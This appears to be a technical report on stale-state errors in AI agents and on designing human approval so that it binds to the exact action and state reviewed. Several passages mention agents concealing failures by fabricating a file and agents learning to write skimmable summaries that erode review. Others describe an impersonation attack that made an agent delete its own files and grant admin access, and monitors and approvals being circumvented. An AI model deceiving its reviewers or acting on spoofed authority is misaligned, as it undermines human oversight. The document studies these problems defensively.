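### Why repeated checks failed

The system a programmer works with may not offer the atomic operation they need. Unix had a function for checking a user's rights and another for opening a file, but no single operation that did both on every version of the system. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no sequence of separate checks and openings can be completely safe against an attacker who always acts at the right moment. Such an attacker could put the permitted file in place before every check and the protected one before every opening, so the program couldn't detect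 the switch however often it repeated the steps.

They therefore tried to make success very unlikely. Their program checked and opened the file, then did both again several times, and compared the opened files to make sure they were the same. With k extra rounds, there are 2k + 1 gaps between successive steps, and an attacker has to make a change in every one of them. If the chance of succeeding in each gap is p and the gaps are independent, the chance of succeeding in all of them is

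p^(2k + 1)

They recommended seven extra rounds, which makes 15 gaps. Even with a 10% chance of success in each gap, the chance of succeeding in all 15 would be 0.1^15, or one in a thousand million million.

Their measurements supported the formula. An attack on the unrepeated check succeeded in about 12% of attempts on a computer with two processors, but in only 1 of 1.5 million on one of their single-processor machines. They also tested a version of the program with pauses that made the gaps easy to exploit. Attacks on this version almost always succeeded without extra rounds, but five extra rounds cut the success rate to about 0.5%.

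A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a paper also called *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, defeated the defence in 92 to 100 of 100 trials, depending on the operating system. Their attack still succeeded in 22 to 100 of 100 trials against 100 extra rounds, and in 83 of 100 against 1,000 rounds on Linux. The original defence's arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly assumed that an attacker had at most a 10% chance of success in each gap. By influencing the program's timing, an attacker could make success in each gap close to certain.

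Borisov and colleagues recommended removing the gap between the check and the action. A program can start a helper that has only the user's rights and let the helper open the file. The operating system checks those rights as part of opening the file, and the helper passes the file descriptor back to the program. This combines both standard remedies. On their Linux machine, this method took 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for seven rounds of repeated checks and 393 for 100 rounds.

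A shorter gap still lowers the risk from ordinary changes. But as with the staleness formula, the odds don't apply to an attacker, who may also be able to slow down the program that makes the check. A short gap alone therefore doesn't show that a system is safe from attackers.

Dean and Hu also tested their defence only against an attack they had written themselves. Rashidi's (2026) survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, finds the same weakness in current work. Every surveyed study that proposed a way to isolate agents or restrict their access measured its success against attacks its own researchers had written.

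### Browser agents that act on an old page

A browser agent carries out tasks on websites, such as buying a ticket or filling in a form. It reads the page, takes several seconds to choose an action and then acts on a page that may have changed in the meantime. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the resulting errors to the lack of an atomic operation, one that would read the page and act on it without the page changing in between. Websites keep running scripts and loading advertisements while the agent's model works, and browsers offer no standard way to stop a page from changing.

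They define the error formally. Let s_c be the state of the page at check time and s_u its state at use time. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. An error occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to something else. If the action is a click at a certain point on the screen, Bind is whatever lies at that point. This may be a "Continue reading" button at check time and a "Subscribe now" button at use time.

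The second half of the condition is enough on its own, because the same action can't refer to two different things in identical states. The first half is still a useful reminder that most changes to a page are harmless. For example, an advertisement that changes colour alters the state but not what the click does.

How much the definition covers depends on how broadly one reads "value". The command to delete a table refers to the same table at 10:00 and at 10:21, so on a narrow reading the database example contains no error. It contains one only if "unused" counts as part of what the command refers to. Shraga and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether the approval would still be correct at the time of use, but this requires a way to judge the action again.

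Jiang and colleagues distinguish three types of change and built DynWeb, a set of test pages that covers them. The table gives one constructed example of each type.

| What changes | Example | Error | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements move | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | The agent clicks on the pop-up | 7 of 10 |
| Data changes | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent, told to pay no more than $600, has chosen to buy it | The agent buys it anyway | 10 of 10 |
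| State expires | A one-time password runs out before the agent enters it | The login fails, and the agent may try again with the same result | 10 of 10 |

The 10 agents were open-source systems, some made only for browsers and others able to operate a whole computer. They were tested on nine constructed cases and five on real websites. The real-website cases included rotating advertisements on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google spreadsheet that several people were editing. None of the real-website cases involved an expired state. Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three failed the nine cases in which data changed or state expired, but none of those in which elements moved.

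These results show that the agents had no protection against such errors, but they do not measure how often the errors happen in everyday use. On the constructed pages, the researchers scheduled the change to fall between the agent's observation and its action. Some of the real cases are also rather strict. An agent failed the Yahoo Finance case if it reported a share price that the page had since updated, but the price changed every few seconds, so a person reading it aloud might fail too. Buying a ticket for $100 more than the user allowed is a clearer mistake.

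Expired state can make an agent fail on every attempt. If the agent takes 15 seconds to plan and each password lasts 10 seconds, the password always expires before the agent uses it, so retrying doesn't help.

### Clicking on a place or on a named element

Some agents act by giving screen coordinates, much as a person uses a mouse. Others name an element in the page's underlying structure and tell the browser to click it. The three agents that coped with moving elements, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, all named elements.

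A click at screen coordinates lands on whatever is there when it arrives, while a click on a named element reaches the same element even if it has moved down the page. File names and file descriptors differ in the same way, since a name can come to refer to a different file but an open descriptor keeps referring to the same one. If the named element has disappeared, the action usually fails, which is a nuisance but much safer than clicking something else and buying the wrong item.

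How an agent acts matters more than how it reads the page. Midscene receives a structured description of the page but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every case with moving elements. WebVoyager combines a structured description with screenshots and acts on elements rather than coordinates, and it passed those cases.

Naming the element does not protect against changed data or expired state. In these cases, as with the deleted table, the agent has the right target, but something about it has changed. The agent finds the correct "Buy" button, but the button now buys a $700 ticket. It finds the correct password field, but enters a code that the website no longer accepts.

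### Checking the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence that covers all three types. It works as follows:

1. When the agent reads the page, the software starts recording changes to the page's structure, its text and the size of its visible elements.
2. It keeps recording while the model chooses an action.
3. Just before the action, it looks at the record.
4. If nothing has changed, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels it and alerts the user.

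The software ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour. The researchers added the software to one of the 10 agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent made the error in every case without the software and in none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds that the model typically takes.

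They also tried warning the agent in its instructions that pages may change. This made no measurable difference, probably because the agent still chose its action from an old page and then carried it out without looking again.

The check and the click remain separate operations, about 0.13 seconds apart. This gap is about 77 times shorter than a 10-second planning period. The researchers estimated that an attacker who made a change at the best possible moment would hit the gap with a probability of 0.13/5, or 2.6%, if planning time were equally likely to be anything between 10 and 15 seconds. In two sets of 1,000 real trials, the change caused two errors in one set and three in the other.

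Those numbers are reassuring about accidents, but they depend on an attacker being unable to tell when the check will happen. The repeated file checks relied on a similar assumption, so it would be unwise to treat 0.2% or 0.3% as an upper limit. The researchers suggest having the browser remove the gap between check and action. An agent could submit a click together with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. Alternatively, the browser could briefly freeze the part of the page that the action concerns.

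Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, tested a similar check for agents that control a whole desktop. In ten tasks, the delay between the screenshot and the click averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from about 3 to 13 seconds. Xu's software takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the old one, all in less than 0.1 seconds. It stopped the click in all 180 trials in which the screen had visibly changed and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials.

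However, it missed almost all changes that left the screen looking the same. In 45 trials where the button looked the same but did something different, the check stopped the click only once, because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. Software that monitors the page's structure might detect such a change, but it would miss a window from another program that covers the browser. Neither method would detect a price increase in the shop's database while the page still displays the old price, because a check can only detect changes in the information it has access to.

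### What to do when the check finds a change

Cancelling an action prevents the error but doesn't complete the task. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their software may then stop the agent unnecessarily. Their tests measured how often errors occurred and how long the check took, but not how many tasks the agent could still finish. On a page whose advertisements rotate every few seconds, an agent that needs ten seconds to plan might never be allowed to click.

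*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) found that letting the model choose again from a new screenshot can make things worse. The study compared three policies on tasks in which the screen changed while the model was choosing an action. The software could keep the original action, restart the model, or keep the choice of action and update only its details, such as where to click. The table shows the successes in 100 trials with one of the models tested, Qwen3.8-27B.

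| What happens on the screen | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon moves at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon moves at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

At 2 pixels a second, the original click still hit the balloon. Restarting the model added several seconds, and by then the balloon had drifted away from the new position too. A restart worked only when the screen had stopped changing by the time the model finished. Updating the click took about a millisecond and didn't involve the model, so it succeeded in all four situations.

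Updating an action's coordinates is enough only if the intended action is still right. In another task, a trading signal reversed while the model was working, so the correct action became the opposite and the agent had to make a new decision. The updates were also specific to each task. Someone had to write software that linked the click to the balloon and could find the balloon again.

The paper's title refers to four moments: when the screen changes, when the agent receives a picture of it, when the decision becomes final, and when the action arrives. Knowing their order helps to choose a remedy. In two test runs, an agent tried to click on a notification and failed. Both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the picture, so the delay alone does not distinguish the runs. In one run, the notification disappeared after the decision was final, so faster delivery might have helped. In the other,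 it disappeared before the decision was final, but the agent's latest picture still showed it, so the agent needed a newer picture.

### Errors between one tool call and the next

Agents that use tools instead of a screen make the same kind of error over several steps. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar, spend two seconds choosing its next step and then book the hour, even though someone else took it during those two seconds. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this problem in *Mind the Gap* with a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench.

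They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed the tasks designed to test a different kind of attack and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. Then they manually examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. In 56 of the 66, one call read something and a later call depended on it being unchanged.

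That is 85% of the tasks, but the figure measures how often an error is possible, not how often one occurs. What the agent checked may not change between the calls, and if it does, the harm may be small. The figure mainly shows that checking something and then acting on it is a normal way for agents to work, so a designer can't treat it as a rare pattern to forbid.

They tried three defences. One rewrote the user's request to steer the agent away from vulnerable plans. Like the warning to the browser agent, this had hardly any effect, reducing the number of such plans from 55 to 53. Most requests were so specific that they left the agent little choice of tools.

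Another defence monitored the agent's sequence of tool calls for risky pairs and stopped the agent when it found one. A language model had labelled the pairs in advance from descriptions of the tools. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the correct solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The same two tools can be risky in one task and harmless in another, and the monitor had no information about the user's request.

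The last defence combined two tools into one, so the second call followed the first without waiting for the model. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences together, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

The 12% seems low, given that the researchers had judged 55 of the 66 plans (83%) vulnerable by hand. It probably includes only the vulnerable sequences that the monitor detected. The monitor detected 14% of them, which would be about 8 of the 66 tasks, or 12%. If so, the drop to 8% is a difference of about three tasks, and both figures leave out most vulnerable runs.

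Fusing is the most promising of the three, but it doesn't make the calls strictly atomic, since something could still change in the remaining 0.08 seconds. It also prevents the model from thinking about the first call's result before the second call runs. That is fine for "book this hour if it is free", where a fixed rule can handle the result, but it would not work for "read the complaint and refund the customer if it seems justified", because the model has to judge the complaint before issuing a refund.

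### When a person's approval sits in the gap

A person's approval is also a judgement made between two calls, but it takes much longer. The table applies the earlier staleness formula, 1 − e^(−cT), to gaps of different lengths, again assuming six relevant changes an hour.

| Gap | Length | Chance of a relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| From Jiang and colleagues' check to the click | 0.13 seconds | 0.02% |
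| Between two tool calls in Lilienthal and Hong's tests | 1.8 seconds | 0.3% |
| From the screenshot to the click in Xu's tests | 6.5 seconds | 1.1% |
| Median wait for a user's next message in Zhu and colleagues' sessions | 1.4 minutes | 13% |
| From the snapshot to the deletion of the 40 tables | 21 minutes | 88% |

When nobody is attacking the system, an agent that acts by itself can often accept a risk of around 1% that its information is outdated, if the action is easy to undo. If the agent has to wait for a person to answer, the same rate of change will often make the information outdated before it acts. The wait also makes attacks easier, because an attacker with an hour to alter a payment request doesn't have to do it in the brief interval between an automated check and the action.

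An action can even come before its approval. Versions of the coding agent Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it. Rashidi lists this flaw, which Anthropic has since fixed, as evidence that such errors occur in real products. Rashidi also names authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever" as one of four root causes of the problems the survey covers.

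Neither of the standard remedies transfers easily to a human approval. No system can combine a person's judgement and a deletion into one uninterrupted operation. The nearest equivalent is a lock, which could stop everyone from using the 40 tables from 10:00 until the agent has deleted them or the reviewer has refused. That would remove the second of Bishop and Dilger's conditions, but it would also block the billing report for 21 minutes, or overnight if the reviewer had gone home. Locks make sense for things that nobody else needs in the meantime, such as a private copy of the files.

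A stable reference is easier to provide. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the complete tool call while it waits for approval, then runs exactly that call. This guarantees that the agent carries out only what the reviewer read. It protects an approval the way naming an element protects a click, but neither method checks whether the action is still appropriate. The stored command would still delete all 40 tables that the reviewer approved for deletion, including the one that had since come into use.

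Catching that change requires another check after the person answers. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, the software adds the person's approval to its records, then decides whether to allow the action by evaluating it again against its rules and the current state. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice that someone approves for payment before the company blocks the vendor. The software should then refuse the payment, even though the invoice and the amount haven't changed.

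Such a check needs a record of the earlier state to compare with the present one. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that software which judges a case only at approval doesn't keep the facts, rules and evidence behind the decision, so it can't tell whether the approval still applies if the case later changes. A browser agent can hold the old page in memory for ten seconds, but a system that waits for people has to store this information until they answer.

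A check made after human approval has to be more selective about what counts as a change than one made after the agent's own planning. Suppose a page changes in some harmless way once a minute on average. A rule that cancels the action after any change would stop an agent that plans for 10 seconds about 15% of the time, which may be tolerable. If approval takes 20 minutes, the same rule would cancel almost every action. Someone therefore has to specify which facts the approval depends on, which is harder than recording every change.

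Asking for approval again after each relevant change can be as unhelpful as restarting the model was in the moving balloon example. If every request takes 21 minutes and only 12% of approvals are still valid at the end, the agent will need about eight requests on average, or nearly three hours, to delete its tables. A 4-minute delay would reduce the average to about 1.5 requests, and smaller requests would also help.

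Software also cannot always update an approved action the way it updates a click. Moving the click to the balloon's new position preserves what the user wanted. Keeping the one table that has come into use and deleting the other 39 probably does too, though a careful reviewer might want to know why that table is in use again. Raising an approved payment from $500 to $700 because the price has changed does not, so the agent would need to ask again.

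## What reviewers are shown and how well they judge it

When an agent asks for approval again because something has changed, the reviewer still has to find any problem in what the screen shows. The screen often shows a summary written by the agent, which can mislead the reviewer even if it is only a second old.

### Missing facts and old facts

A fresh copy would correct an outdated snapshot, but it would not supply a fact that the agent left out. Suppose the database agent has read a note that three of the 40 tables feed the year-end accounts, but it leaves the note out and describes the tables as unused. Refreshing this request changes nothing, because everything in it is true. The reviewer needs the missing fact but has no particular reason to suspect that one is missing.

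The agent whose action is under review usually chooses which facts the reviewer sees. If it has misunderstood the note about the accounts, it will probably propose the wrong deletion and leave the note out of its summary. Faas and colleagues, drawing on Baum and Laux, argue that people can assess a system effectively only if their judgement is at least partly independent of it. A reviewer who knows the database only through the agent's summary has little independence. Some summaries are also false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for instance by fabricating a file.

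When a summary leaves out dates, a reviewer can't tell from it how old the information is. The statement that no program has used the tables recently could be based on a search from a minute ago or on a log copied last night. The time printed on the request doesn't solve this, because the facts in it can have very different ages.

The staleness formula extends to such a mixture. If each fact changes independently, at its own rate c and with its own age T, the chance that at least one is out of date is

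1 − e^(−(c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + …))

Suppose the request depends on which tables are in use, which changes 6 times an hour, and on which department owns them, which changes once in 30 days. If the agent checked use 4 minutes ago and ownership 3 days ago, the expected number of changes since then is 0.4 + 0.1, and the risk that at least one fact has changed is 39%. Most of that risk comes from table use, even though the agent checked it more recently. If the information about use came from a ten-hour-old log instead, the risk would be nearly 100%, but a summary without dates would look the same.

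### How well people find an agent's mistakes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find mistakes using an agent's trace, the record of its steps. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. All participants worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents.

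In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could read the agent's plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened six times. Only three of those people noticed. In another task, the log recorded three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log. The entry was already wrong when it was recorded, so a more up-to-date log would not have helped.

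For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation display linked phrases in a written answer to screenshots. A specification gave a checklist of the answer's requirements, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct and could also open the full trace.

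| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows the process clearly, but the agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly.

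The third study tested a display that linked a specification to the full trace and highlighted the relevant passages. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time taken to judge an answer, when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
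| Average confidence when people missed an error (from 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. People found errors faster with the new display, but with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for this effect includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero.

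The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. It used the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick, which a reviewer could easily mistake for an independent check.

Everyday reviewers might well do worse than these participants, who knew they were looking for errors, had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web. Several participants said they wouldn't make such an effort in daily life.

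### Approval fatigue

People who must approve many requests may stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Claude Code used to ask before each command or edit by default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model screens the agent's actions instead.

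Users who approve 97% of commands may still be reviewing them carefully, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve even more. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejections are only weak evidence that they review commands carefully.

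An experiment described in the same announcement is stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

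The testers rejected the dangerous commands in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of them early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Human review would have added very little to the automated check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers rejected only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so those may have been harder for people to recognize too. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

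The test has several limits. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had little to lose if a command damaged a project that wasn't theirs. The announcement doesn't give the number of harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. The danger was also visible in the commands themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people or models recognize a command that has become dangerous because something changed. The command to delete the 40 tables, for example, was harmless at 10:11 and dangerous at 10:21, though its text was the same.

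Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They may read such requests more carefully if they see only a few, but the experiment didn't test that.

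Mitchell and colleagues worry that approval fatigue could reinforce itself. If developers count approvals as successes when training agents, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then examine the requests even less. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine gives its user a document to evaluate, while an agent's user has to keep track of a plan as the agent carries it out. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session suggests that practice doesn't help in the short run, but it can't show whether people improve over months.

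Proposed remedies include regular breaks, asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment in effect tested each person with one planted error.

Better screens may solve only some of reviewers' problems. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their feedback made any difference. A new filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, but the tutors remained unsure about the effect of their feedback. The study was about the tutors' experience of the work, so it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

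### Iran Air Flight 655

A person who asks for up-to-date information can also get up-to-date information about the wrong thing. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat.

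Crew members of the USS Vincennes told their captain that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending towards the ship. It was actually climbing, and the ship's computers had the correct altitude throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) attributes the error mainly to stress, and says that crew members who were sure they faced an F-14 may have unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. It also suggests that someone may have read out the aircraft's shrinking distance and others may have mistaken it for altitude.

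Another explanation is that the captain used an outdated track number when he asked about the airliner. The ship's system gave each aircraft a four-digit track number, and the airliner's changed from 4474 to 4131, the number that another American ship was using for it. In *The Fog of War*, published by the US Navy's history office, Cox (2018) writes that the system then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

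The inquiry's own timeline supports part of this account. It lists both track numbers for the airliner and records that a crew member briefly selected 4474 about two minutes before the launch. By then, 4474 referred to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, yet two crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and concluded that confusion between two aircraft mattered more than stress.

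The Department of Defense inquiry ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But someone could still have asked about the old number, 4474. A stronger objection to the mix-up explanation is that the system dropped 4474 forty seconds after the crew member selected it, apparently just before the captain began to hear reports of a descent. Some times in the timeline are estimates, so this order isn't certain. Confusion over the old number could have started the mistake, but it doesn't easily explain why a crew member kept reporting a falling altitude.

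An outdated reference probably also caused the airliner's mistaken identification as an F-14. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, to read its identification signal. The marker on his screen followed the aircraft, but the equipment kept reading signals from the area around the airport, which military aircraft also used. It probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. A browser agent makes a similar error when it clicks on a fixed point on the screen after the page has moved.

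Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because little time was left and much else was uncertain. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude, and he relied on his crew to read it from smaller displays. The inquiry recommended adding altitude to the large screens, and Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

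### The school strike in Minab

Outdated information may also have contributed to an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began on 28 February 2026. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each.

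The role of AI in the strike is in dispute. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had.

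The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the people who approved the strike could see how old their information was. If they couldn't, even a careful review of the target file might not have revealed the problem.

### What an approval screen should show

The table shows what a better request for the 40 tables might have contained when the reviewer opened it at 10:18.

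| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Permanently delete these 40 tables, listed by name |
| The age of each fact | Table use checked at 10:00; ownership checked three days ago |
| Changes since the snapshot | One table came into use at 10:12 |
| Assumptions and gaps | Nobody has confirmed that the year-end accounts don't need these tables |

The reviewer needs to see the exact action because an agent's description of it can be wrong, as the shopping-cart log was. Trusted software then has to ensure that the agent runs the action the reviewer saw. But showing the action isn't enough, since 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command they were shown.

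The case for showing the age of each fact is mostly indirect. Reviewers can't estimate how likely a fact is to be out of date without knowing its age, and one date for the whole request hides the differences between facts. But none of these studies tested whether people make better decisions when they see the ages. A reviewer who sees "18 minutes ago" may not know whether that is too old, so it would help to also show how often the fact usually changes.

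A list of changes saves the reviewer from having to work out what changed. Three participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked to see more clearly what had changed when the agent revised its plan. Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing a before-and-after comparison of a finished batch of work. A screen that names the table that changed would probably help more than a warning that only says something has changed. In Liu, Fang and Qian's tests, that kind of warning only partly helped language models.

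The evidence for listing assumptions and gaps is mixed. In the second study, participants were most accurate with the specification display, and two used its assumptions to find errors. One participant praised it for showing what the agent had failed to find. But the third study's display also listed assumptions, and people missed as many wrong answers as before.

Where possible, the facts on the screen should come from the database or its logs, not from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. Similarly, auto mode's second model now receives the current state of a code project before a command that could discard unsaved work in it. Anthropic reports that the model missed 12% of simulated attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after changes that mainly gave it more information about its surroundings.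 People may benefit less from extra information because they need time to read it.

The screen therefore has to be selective. The captain of the Vincennes had plenty of data, but Crowe thought he needed a way to separate the crucial information from the rest. For the 40 tables, the screen should show the change at 10:12 first and the other 39 tables below it, with the full log a click away. Such a screen could be tested with planted requests that each contain one outdated fact.

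## Tying an approval to the exact action and state reviewed

A reviewer can judge a request correctly and still authorize the wrong thing if the software applies the answer to a different action or at a different moment. The simplest approval is a "yes" stored with the agent's current run. It doesn't record the command, the tables or the time, so the agent could use it for whatever it does next. Binding the approval adds that record, so it covers one exact action in one state and can be used only once, within a limited time.

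### What an approval should record

The most basic entry is the complete action with all its arguments. In the database example, that is the command to delete 40 tables, each listed by name. "Delete the unused tables" would be too vague, because the tables it covers depend on when the agent runs it. Without an exact record, an agent or an attacker can change the command after the reviewer has approved it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) simulated this attack. It always succeeded when the approval covered a whole run or session, and always failed when the approval covered the full command. Software usually ties an approval to the full command by storing a digest, a short code calculated from the command that changes if any part of the command does.

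To protect the billing data, the approval also needs to record the state the reviewer relied on, which was that no program was using the 40 tables at 10:00. At 10:21, the software can compare that record with the current state, find that the billing report's table is now in use, and refuse the deletion.

Tying an approval to the version of the agent's plan can catch changes in what the agent knows. If the agent finds the note about the year-end accounts while it waits, a check of the tables would still pass. But if the software numbers each revision of the plan, an approval for plan 1 is no longer valid once the agent has moved to plan 2. This fails if the agent reads the note but doesn't realize it should revise its plan, because the number stays the same and the approval remains valid.

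An expiry time covers facts that software can't look up again, such as the reviewer's belief that the finance department has finished with last year's figures. The staleness formula shows how long the approval can last. To keep the risk of a relevant change below p, its age must stay below

T = −ln(1 − p)/c

At a 1% risk that the underlying fact has changed, an approval can last about 7 hours if the fact changes about once in 30 days, but only 6 seconds if it changes 6 times an hour, as the use of the 40 tables does. Expiry times therefore work for facts that change slowly, but software has to recheck those that change quickly. The expiry period should start from the last check of the fact.

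Limiting an approval to a single use prevents the agent from repeating the approved action. Suppose an agent sends a payment and its computer crashes before the result is recorded. After restarting, the agent finds a valid approval and pays again. To prevent this, the software has to mark the approval as used before sending the payment. A crash between the two steps then uses up the approval without a payment, and someone has to check whether the payment went through, but this is usually better than paying twice.

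Finally, the record should include the approver's identity, verified in a way that neither the agent nor an outsider can fake. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos* in which someone changed their display name on the chat service Discord to the name of an agent's owner. The agent accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the impostor administrative access. The software should also confirm that the approver had the right to authorize this kind of action, and keep the whole record where the agent can't edit it.

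### The check at use time

The following pseudocode shows how software could use these entries for a database action.

```
run_approved(approval):
    if the approver may not authorize this action:    refuse
    if the approval has expired:                      refuse
    if the agent's plan version has changed:          refuse
    if claim(approval) fails:                         refuse

    begin transaction
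        lock the data that the approval depends on
        if a recorded condition no longer holds:
            cancel the transaction and refuse
        run the stored action
    commit
```

The claim changes the approval's status from "unused" to "used" in one uninterrupted operation. If two copies of the agent try to use the same approval at once, only one succeeds. The software then runs the stored action and ignores any new version the agent supplies.

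The lock prevents anyone from starting to use a table between the last check and the deletion. It lasts only for the fraction of a second that the software needs to check and act, unlike a lock held during the human review.

### The database methods behind it

Database designers met the same problem when many users changed the same data. Most early systems made each user lock the data they were working on. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981), Kung and Robinson proposed methods without locks, which they called optimistic because they relied on the hope that conflicts would not occur. A transaction, meaning a group of operations that belong together, has three phases:

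1. In the read phase, it reads the data and prepares its changes on private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the system checks whether other transactions have made conflicting changes in the meantime.
3. In the write phase, it makes its changes permanent if it passed validation. Otherwise the system discards them and the transaction starts again.

A bound approval works in much the same way. The agent's preparation and the person's review together form a long read phase, the check made when the approval is used is the validation, and the approved action is the write.

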